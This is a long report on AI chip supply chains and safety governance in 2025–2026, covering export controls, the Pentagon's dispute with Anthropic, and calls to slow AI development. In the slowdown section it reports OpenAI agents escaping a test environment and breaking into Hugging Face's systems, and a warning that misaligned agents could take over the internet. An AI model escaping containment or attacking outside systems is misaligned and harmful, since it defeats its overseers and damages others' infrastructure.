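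The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the government require checks on exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows site inspections, statements from the companies, or location signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

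By the end of November Nvidia was supporting controls. It said it would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide and urged Congress to give the rule a firmer legal basis (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). It also created a chief compliance officer post that will report to both the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board.

The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to the government. It made the announcement two weeks after BIS unveiled the rule, and just before Huang was due to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China. A June letter from the Senate Banking Committee had quoted Huang's claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and contrasted it with recent smuggling indictments. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

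Nvidia also had less to lose than before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his and now claimed to support him.

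The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this Scott's first signal of support. Of the other two bills, one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

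### Contracts that require safety

A supplier could put a safety condition in its contract. Suppose Google agreed to rent Anthropic a large computing cluster on the condition that an outside tester first examined whether Anthropic's latest model could help with cyberattacks. Google could withhold the cluster until Anthropic sent it the tester's report. Google would see only the report, so the report's value would depend on the tester's skill and independence.

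Google could afford to carry out this threat. Anthropic's yearly commitment is about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent company, so withholding the computers for a month would cost Google roughly 0.3% of a year's revenue, and less if it rented them to another customer. Broadcom would lose about 3% of a year's revenue if it went a month without Anthropic's payments.

Google competes with Anthropic, so if it withheld computing capacity over a safety concern, Anthropic might suspect it of using safety as an excuse to delay a rival. The two companies would need to agree in advance on the tester, the standard and a deadline for the decision. They would also have to change their contract if it doesn't already allow Google to withhold capacity on safety grounds. Otherwise, doing so might be a breach serious enough to let Anthropic walk away from at least $121.3 billion of payments.

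The condition would miss any danger that the tests didn't cover. Anthropic could also turn to Amazon or Microsoft, unless they imposed the same condition. The partners could also agree to drop it, and a regulator might never hear of the change.

Suppliers already attach many other conditions. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

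These conditions show that Nvidia can make demands of firms that need its chips. With a list of customers and their capacity needs, it already has much of the information it would need to identify the largest training projects and ask about testing. But its published requirements suggest other priorities. Nvidia says its standards for cloud partners cover the full operation of a data centre, including storage, networking, security and fleet management, all of which concern running the computers well rather than what customers train on them. Nvidia has also said it would cut off unsafe customers, but a contract that defined "unsafe" would be a stronger commitment.

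Governments have attached conditions to supply as well. In January 2026 the Federal Register (2026) published terms for licensing exports of certain chips to China. The buyer must check its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote use, and shipments of any such chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users. When the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for Saudi Arabia's Humain and the United Arab Emirates' G42, it imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025).

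The best precedent for a safety condition between partners is probably the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up to review powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft was OpenAI's cloud provider, investor and distributor, so close dependence did produce a safety check in this case. The check failed at least once. Microsoft, which as the supplier might have been expected to restrain OpenAI, admitted in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it.

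The table shows how far each kind of check had got by early December 2026.

| Check | Status | Suppliers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to supply data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | American law since 19 November 2026 | Nvidia supports it |
| Customer checks by Chinese buyers of certain chips | Condition of American export licences since January 2026 | Exporters must meet it to get a licence |
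| Location or inventory checks on exported chips | Proposed in the Chip Security Act | The industry association opposed it; Nvidia is making its own tool compulsory for some customers |
| Cloud companies' reports of large training runs | Proposed in the United States in 2024 but not made final before Biden's order was revoked | No known general commitment |
| Safety testing as a condition of supply | No general legal requirement | No published contract terms |

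### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already work together on safety, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes advice on testing and managing risks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

In March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models or safeguards, attempts to misuse them, and new abilities that could cause serious harm. For example, if one company found a phrase that got past its filters, it could warn the others before criminals tried it on their models. Each company benefits directly from such warnings, just as the chipmakers that funded ASML's research all expected better machines.

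The Forum covers only part of the supply chain. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run clouds and design chips, but they qualify for membership because they develop advanced models. The Forum's six members did not include Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML, a memory maker or a neocloud. So most of the companies best placed to count chips were not in the group that discusses what makes a model dangerous.

Nothing the Forum has published obliges a member to delay a model or stop supplying a developer. Members may have a contractual duty to keep one another's secrets, but each decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release. The Forum currently cannot make anyone meet a standard, but it could still help by writing the one that a supply contract would require, especially if chip suppliers joined.

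### Privacy, power and competition law

Customer checks would give suppliers sensitive information. Google could learn a good deal about Anthropic's plans from the size and timing of a training run, and Nvidia could use a list of neoclouds' customers to decide whom to favour. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small users and developing ways to verify facts without revealing the underlying data. A cloud company might, for example, prove to a regulator that a run was below the threshold without describing the model. Sending reports to a regulator instead of a supplier would solve most of the commercial problem, but the regulator could still leak them.

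These controls could also concentrate power. A government could deny computing power to its critics as well as to reckless companies, and a chip designer could use a safety rule to punish customers that buy from AMD. Sastry and colleagues suggest limiting such controls to risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs, reviewing them periodically, and giving those affected procedural protection. These safeguards would be easier to enforce under a public law than under a private contract that outsiders can't read.

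Suppliers may worry about lost sales more than they admit in public, but the checks can also help sales. If a chip's location can be verified, the government may allow its sale in places where it would otherwise forbid it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks. He also said the company would happily use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

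Competition law is a more serious obstacle to joint action. American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Nvidia, AMD and Google agreed to refuse chips to a developer, a court might treat the agreement as a boycott. A safety motive would not necessarily protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

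A company acting alone has much more freedom to choose its customers than companies acting together, although one as dominant as Nvidia has less than most. Companies can also share safety research without agreeing on whom to supply. If they want every supplier to impose the same condition, the safest way is for a government to require it. A legal requirement would also remove the fear of losing customers to a less careful competitor.

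### Who produced the checks

Governments produced most of the checks that exist. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule that BIS issued, Congress pushed for location tracking, and Nvidia made its tool compulsory only when the administration and Congress were both pressing it. Nvidia built the tool before any law required it, but lawmakers had already proposed such a law. The demand for customer lists may also have a commercial purpose, because Nvidia would like its scarce chips to go where customers are waiting for them.

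Dependence made the checks much easier to impose, as it did with export controls on lithography machines. Neoclouds accept Nvidia's conditions because they have few other sources of comparable chips, so the government can reach hundreds of data centres through one company. The dependence is one-sided, and neither Nvidia nor the neoclouds had shown much interest in such controls before the government did.

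The resulting checks also reflect the government's aim of keeping advanced computing away from China, so a developer in California that is careless about safety can pass all of them. They could help with safety if a later law also required suppliers to ask about testing.

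## The Pentagon's action against Anthropic and its partners' response

The US government has also used its power over the supply chain against a developer's safety limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told every company that did business with the US military to stop doing business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and Anthropic can't operate without it. The three companies had to decide how far to support Anthropic, their partner, at the risk of losing the Pentagon, a much older customer.

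### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

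In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

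On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

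The Pentagon had a real concern, which economists would call a fear of hold-up. Once the military had built Claude into its systems, Anthropic might use that dependence to influence military decisions. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that the Pentagon can't accept the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have avoided this risk by buying from another vendor, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from.

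Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, but it later estimated that the wider restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It refused anyway, which is good evidence that it meant what it said about the two limits. Nothing in the court's account suggests that a supplier or investor had asked it to adopt them.

### Two designations, two courts

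On 4 March Anthropic received notice that the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What it covers | Sensitive national security systems | Many kinds of information technology, including cloud services |
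| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions to it. The Pentagon warned in its memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version first. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin found no reason to suspect this.

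She ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court disagreed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. The majority also found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, so the two courts differ on the Constitution as well as on the wording of two laws.

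At the hearing in May, both judges who later formed the majority stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. The judges' concern therefore also applied to the models the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's rivals, but the government had lost trust only in Anthropic.

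On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. There seems to have been no decision since.

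Defence contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but can use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported in April after preliminary rulings in the two cases. Some may go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### Who kept trading

Hegseth's order of 27 February went much further than either designation. Taken literally, it would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost its computing power as well as its customers. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the formal designation applied only when they used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. The government later admitted that no statute allowed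 the wider ban, and Lin suspended it on 26 March. Hegseth had not withdrawn it before then, so a nervous company might have obeyed it.

Anthropic's largest partners kept working with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft continued to sell Claude through their clouds, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in November, while the Section 4713 designation was still in force. The cloud companies presumably had to keep Claude out of their own work for the Pentagon, as other contractors did.

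Some smaller partners and customers were less steadfast. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work was unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

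This difference fits how much each company depended on Anthropic. A business that uses Claude for one contract can often replace it within weeks. Google and Amazon owned large stakes in Anthropic and stood to earn many billions from renting it computers, so leaving would have been expensive for them. It would also have been premature, since the order was legally weak and Anthropic was already challenging it.

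### Who defended Anthropic

Microsoft made the clearest public defence of Anthropic. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, it submitted a brief to the California court as an outside party. Microsoft (2026) asked the court to temporarily suspend the Section 3252 designation for existing contracts, but did not ask it to rule that Anthropic was right.

Most of the brief is about the burden on contractors. The Pentagon had allowed itself six months to replace Claude but gave its contractors no transition period. Microsoft had built Claude into products it sold to the military, and would have had to find every use of the model, redesign the products and check that they still met their contracts. Microsoft also objected to the precedent, saying that the government had never publicly used this power against an American company, and that if it could do so over a contract dispute, every technology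 supplier would have to plan for the same action against one of its partners.

Microsoft was protecting what economists call a specific investment, in this case its work on building Claude into those products. Its dependence on Claude therefore gave it a reason to defend Anthropic. But a longer transition period would have met much of Microsoft's complaint, even if the Pentagon had then excluded Claude permanently.

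GeekWire described the brief as a sign of deepening ties between the two companies. That may also be true, but Microsoft would have had plenty of reason to file it even without any loyalty to Anthropic.

By late August, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia had filed no briefs in their own names in the appeals court, though trade associations had, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Two weeks later TechNet and three other trade associations (2026) replied that the harm reached the whole technology industry. They described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and warned that companies might decide government work was no longer worth the risk. Their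 arguments concerned contract disputes, legal procedure, compliance costs and free speech, not whether AI should operate weapons.

An association lets its members oppose the government without signing individually, which is useful to companies with large federal contracts. But its brief doesn't show what any particular member thought. Not filing a brief is also weak evidence of indifference, since Amazon or Google could have spoken to officials privately or decided that Anthropic's lawyers were enough.

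Amazon and Google had much larger stakes in Anthropic than Microsoft did. If shared ownership reliably led companies to defend each other in public, Amazon and Google would have been the most likely to file. Their business with the government may have discouraged them from filing. Google also competes with Anthropic and could gain from its exclusion. Nvidia needs the government's goodwill on export licences, and it can sell chips to whichever developer gets the military's work.

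Some employees of OpenAI and Google, both rivals of Anthropic, filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. They had no contract to protect and took some risk of annoying their employers.

### What the rivals did with the opening

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater", according to a press report that the California court describes. Microsoft described the agreement more favorably in its brief, citing it as an example of a company negotiating new terms on the same issues and as a reason to think Anthropic and the Pentagon could settle.

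It is less clear how much work moved and to whom. Controlplane Labs' blog post *The Brief That Wrote Itself* says the Pentagon was shifting Anthropic's classified work to Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If so, Google was at once Anthropic's supplier, its shareholder and one of its replacements. Google could then gain from the Pentagon's decision whatever it thought of the limits, though it need not have wanted Anthropic punished.

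### Defending a partner and sharing its limits

A company can support a partner by continuing to trade with it, by defending it against an outside attack, or by adopting the partner's safety limits. Only adopting the limits directly changes how the company's own products affect the public.

| | Kept up trade | Defended Anthropic in court | Adopted its two limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, by asking for a temporary pause | Stated a similar but narrower view |
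| Google | Yes | No brief of its own in the appeals court | No evidence in the court records |
| Amazon | Yes | No brief of its own in the appeals court | No evidence in the court records |
| Nvidia | Yes, and bought shares | No brief of its own in the appeals court | No evidence in the court records |

There is strong evidence that trade continued, and good evidence that Microsoft defended Anthropic, at least for a time and for its own reasons. There is hardly any evidence that a partner adopted Anthropic's limits.

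Microsoft came closest to endorsing Anthropic's limits. Its brief says that American AI should not conduct mass surveillance at home or "start a war without human control". The first principle matches Anthropic's limit on surveillance. The second is considerably weaker than Anthropic's rule, which would also bar a drone from choosing and killing its own targets in a war that humans had already started. Microsoft presented both principles as views the government already shared, and did not say it would write them into its contracts or turn down military work that broke them.

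A partner that adopted Anthropic's limits would have had to give something up. Google, for example, could have refused to supply its Gemini models for the uses that Anthropic had ruled out. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other vendors had never raised its concerns. He was bargaining, so he may have exaggerated, but his threat to replace Claude depended on those vendors being willing to do what Anthropic would not. If several of them had independently insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Claude. Anthropic's partners helped it survive the consequences of refusing by continuing to trade with it, but they did not make the Pentagon any more likely to accept the limits.

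## The 2026 dispute between AI developers and Nvidia over slowing down

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI developers said that AI was advancing too fast and asked for limits on their own companies. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, which sold most of the industry its chips, disagreed and said the industry should go as fast as it could. Nvidia and its largest customers depend heavily on each other, so the dispute is a test of whether mutual dependence leads firms to agree about safety.

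### From the employees' letter to Anthropic's delay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,324 signatories by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. It said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

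The government was already holding some models back. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' problem to a well-known game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. In this invented example, the numbers are one developer's gains:

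| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 8 | 2 |
| Developer races | 10 | 5 |

Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5. Each would get 8 if they could slow down together and check that the other was doing so.

That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer was good enough at aligning its models (making them behave as intended) and monitoring them "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

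On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, the Hugging Face incident worried him because an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

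Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed on social media that AI development should slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, New York Times).

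Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced work. The last principle would block a model that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei still opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

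Anthropic had also delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff away from making models more capable. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

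In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. But the delay cost Anthropic's suppliers very little, because Anthropic kept selling its current models and still owed the cloud companies their minimum payments. The suppliers' acceptance of the delay is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a longer slowdown.

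### What Huang said, and when

Huang's most cautious remark came at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, where President Trump phoned him on stage to call fears of AI a hoax. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang did not use the word himself. He said that apocalyptic predictions had no basis in science, but also that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina's headline dates the remark to August, but the Associated Press reported Trump calling AI risks a hoax on 14 September. If that was the same call, Huang spoke two days after Amodei's essay.

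*AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) paraphrases Huang as also suggesting, at around this time, that alarm about AI's use in cyberattacks doubles as a sales pitch. The suggestion has some merit, because a developer that warns that its model can break into computers is also telling customers how capable the model is. But a chip seller's reassurances can also serve its commercial interests.

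On 17 September, Huang spoke about AI safety at a summit in Scotland convened by King Charles. "If it's not ready, just hold it back," he said (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). He also forecast that Nvidia's chip sales would double. In an interview a day later, he urged the industry to build AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry would never ship products before they were ready.

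Huang gave a fuller explanation to Ezra Klein of the New York Times in an interview published on 23 September, which *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes. He said the Hugging Face incident had revealed two engineering problems. Testers had not isolated the agents properly, and nobody had specified which ways of reaching the software's goal were off limits. He said developers should not ship a product they could not control, and that "we have to shut the labs down" if they said there was no way to contain their experiments.

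Most of these statements are consistent if Huang was distinguishing between developing a model and releasing it. A developer could then build a model as fast as possible but not release it until it passed its tests. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so delaying a release would not have prevented the attack. Better containment, which Huang also wanted, might have prevented it. He and Amodei disagree about whether containment can improve as fast as the models do. Huang's remark at the All-In Summit was closer to Amodei's view, since he accepted that a company might need to slow development as well as releases.

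Huang also told Klein that nobody was pushing developers to ship untested products, and that companies shipping unsafe ones faced civil and perhaps criminal liability. In terms of the table above, he thinks racing is less rewarding than developers fear, because a reckless developer will end up in court. This is plausible when a product injures an identifiable customer, but less convincing for research, where a developer gains from speed within months and much of the harm might fall on people who can't trace it to its source.

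### "It's a hypothetical, but yes"

In October, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, 2026). But he said Nvidia would talk to the customer first. He added that Nvidia doesn't run other companies and that there is a limit to how far it will judge their use of a general-purpose technology.

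A supplier's threat to withhold goods is credible only if it can manage without the customer, and Nvidia probably could. Huang said in London that demand would exceed supply for years. A week later, in Berlin, the analyst Nick Patience heard him argue that if a data centre is delayed, Nvidia's computing power goes somewhere else. Nvidia could also sell elsewhere any chips it withheld from a careless developer. It might lose money on any shares in the developer or loans to it, but it would probably lose few sales.

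Cutting off one developer would also do little to slow the field, because other developers would get the chips. Huang could therefore support a cut-off and oppose a slowdown without contradicting himself, and neither position would threaten Nvidia's sales.

Huang did not say what would count as irresponsible. He had come closest in September, when he spoke of developers that could not contain their experiments. OpenAI's agents had already escaped by then, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Nvidia had agreed in August to back the financing of an OpenAI data centre with more than $100 billion of credit, and Huang still called the question hypothetical in October. Perhaps he thought that OpenAI had responded responsibly by pausing some of its work, but one escape was evidently not enough for him to call a developer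 irresponsible. A usable standard would have to name things that an outsider could check, such as whether a developer reported an escape within a few days and fixed the fault before resuming work.

Nvidia would also need evidence of how a customer tests its models, which counting chips can't provide. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could provide it if their contracts let them publish their findings or send them to suppliers. Nvidia has had trouble even with the simpler matter of where its chips go. Patience notes that a US Justice Department investigation of the company Megaspeed was still under way in November, and that it raised questions about export compliance across Southeast Asia.

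As for procedure, Huang mentioned only the conversation. A fuller version might run like this:

1. An outside evaluator reports that a developer has broken a written standard.
2. Nvidia tells the developer, which has 30 days to fix the problem or dispute the finding.
3. If it does neither, Nvidia stops new deliveries, and requires cloud companies not to rent the developer any newly delivered chips.
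4. An independent panel decides whether the cut-off should continue and what the developer must do to end it.

Cloud companies could undermine the third step by moving the developer onto their older chips, which Nvidia can't take back. The panel matters because Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and cutting off one would help the other. Without a panel, a developer could reasonably suspect Nvidia of using safety as a pretext to favour a company it has invested in or to punish a customer for buying Google's chips.

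In the same interview, Huang discussed Nvidia's donation of $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety. Nvidia will provide time on advanced computers, which researchers at Oxford, University College London and elsewhere will use to study safeguards and ways to control AI agents. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $250 million would pay for about 2,850 of them running constantly for five years. The donation equals about five hours of Nvidia's data-centre sales, but it is a lot for universities, which usually have far less computing power than the companies whose models they study.

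The donation also fits Huang's view of the problem. He argued that AI is the best monitor of AI, so the way to improve monitoring is to speed up AI, which makes safety a reason to use more chips. He could still be right, since a person cannot read everything that thousands of agents do, but his argument depends on the monitors being more trustworthy than the systems they watch.

### Nvidia after Huang

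Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned on 12 November as president, chief executive and board member. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the resignation to a two-week scandal unrelated to slowing AI. *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the company has since ruled out his return.

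The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. In her first statement she promised to keep serving "our customers, partners, developers and shareholders" and did not mention safety or pacing, though such announcements seldom do. She was in charge at the end of November, when Nvidia came out in favour of export controls, which are about China. Huang testified to Congress in December as a former chief executive. It is unclear whether anyone at Nvidia still feels bound by his "yes", which he gave in conversation and hedged at once.

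### What a slowdown would cost each company

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, including $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres. If a slowdown cut data-centre sales by a tenth for one quarter, Nvidia would lose nearly $11 billion in revenue, more than it paid for its shares in Anthropic.

A mild slowdown might not reduce Nvidia's sales right away, because customers are waiting for chips and the queue would shorten first. It could still hurt Nvidia's share price at once, because investors pay for the growth they expect.

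| Company | Position on slowing down | Likely effect on its sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed under Huang, unclear under Kress | Large: 93% of revenue comes from data centres |
| Google | Hassabis agreed with Amodei | Moderate: fewer chips and less computing to sell, but much other business |
| SpaceX | Musk agreed with Amodei | Possibly large: Anthropic's yearly commitment is up to 63% of its revenue, and Anthropic can cancel |
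| Microsoft | Wants an "emergency brake" on advanced AI | Moderate: slower growth in its cloud |
| Amazon | Unclear | Moderate: slower growth in its cloud |
| Broadcom | Unclear | Large for new orders, small for its existing lease to Anthropic |
| TSMC | Unclear | Large, though it could use some capacity for phone and computer chips |
| ASML | Unclear | Delayed: it had about 14 months of orders at the end of 2025 |

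The Next Web reported in October that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted an authorised person always to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. A headline in The Straits Times says that he called for the brake, but this proposal would not require developers to slow down. A company could install such a switch in every model and still develop new ones as fast as before.

Amazon, Broadcom, TSMC and ASML have all shown that they want AI to grow. For example, Amazon's loans to Anthropic depend on milestones for computing capacity, and a TSMC executive said its investments would help build a bigger ecosystem. But a company can want growth and still think it should be slower, so this evidence doesn't show what the four think of Amodei's plan.

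Among the companies with clear positions, both developers and suppliers supported a slowdown. Google and SpaceX, which supported it, rent computing power to Anthropic. They also train their own models, so a common limit would restrain their rivals as well as themselves. Nvidia sells to all the competitors and gains nothing when they agree to compete less hard.

### Commercial interest or sincere disagreement

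Huang's position was close to the one that would cost Nvidia least. He opposed only the measure that would clearly reduce chip orders. He supported outside auditors, more testing and holding back products that weren't ready, all of which are compatible with buying more chips. He told Klein that the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If evaluation now takes 5% of a developer's computing and everything else stays the same, a tenfold increase would raise its total computing needs by 45%.

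But Huang would probably have said much the same if he sincerely thought the danger was small. He told Klein that Nvidia spends about 80% of its effort on checking its designs and 20% on the designs themselves, whereas AI developers put 80% into making models more capable. After 33 years in that business, he could easily see unsafe AI as a failure of testing. He also distrusts forecasts of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance that AI destroys society at 10%, and Huang pointed out that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, which proved to be bad advice. That mistake doesn't show that the 10% is wrong, but it is a fair reason to ask how Hinton arrived at it.

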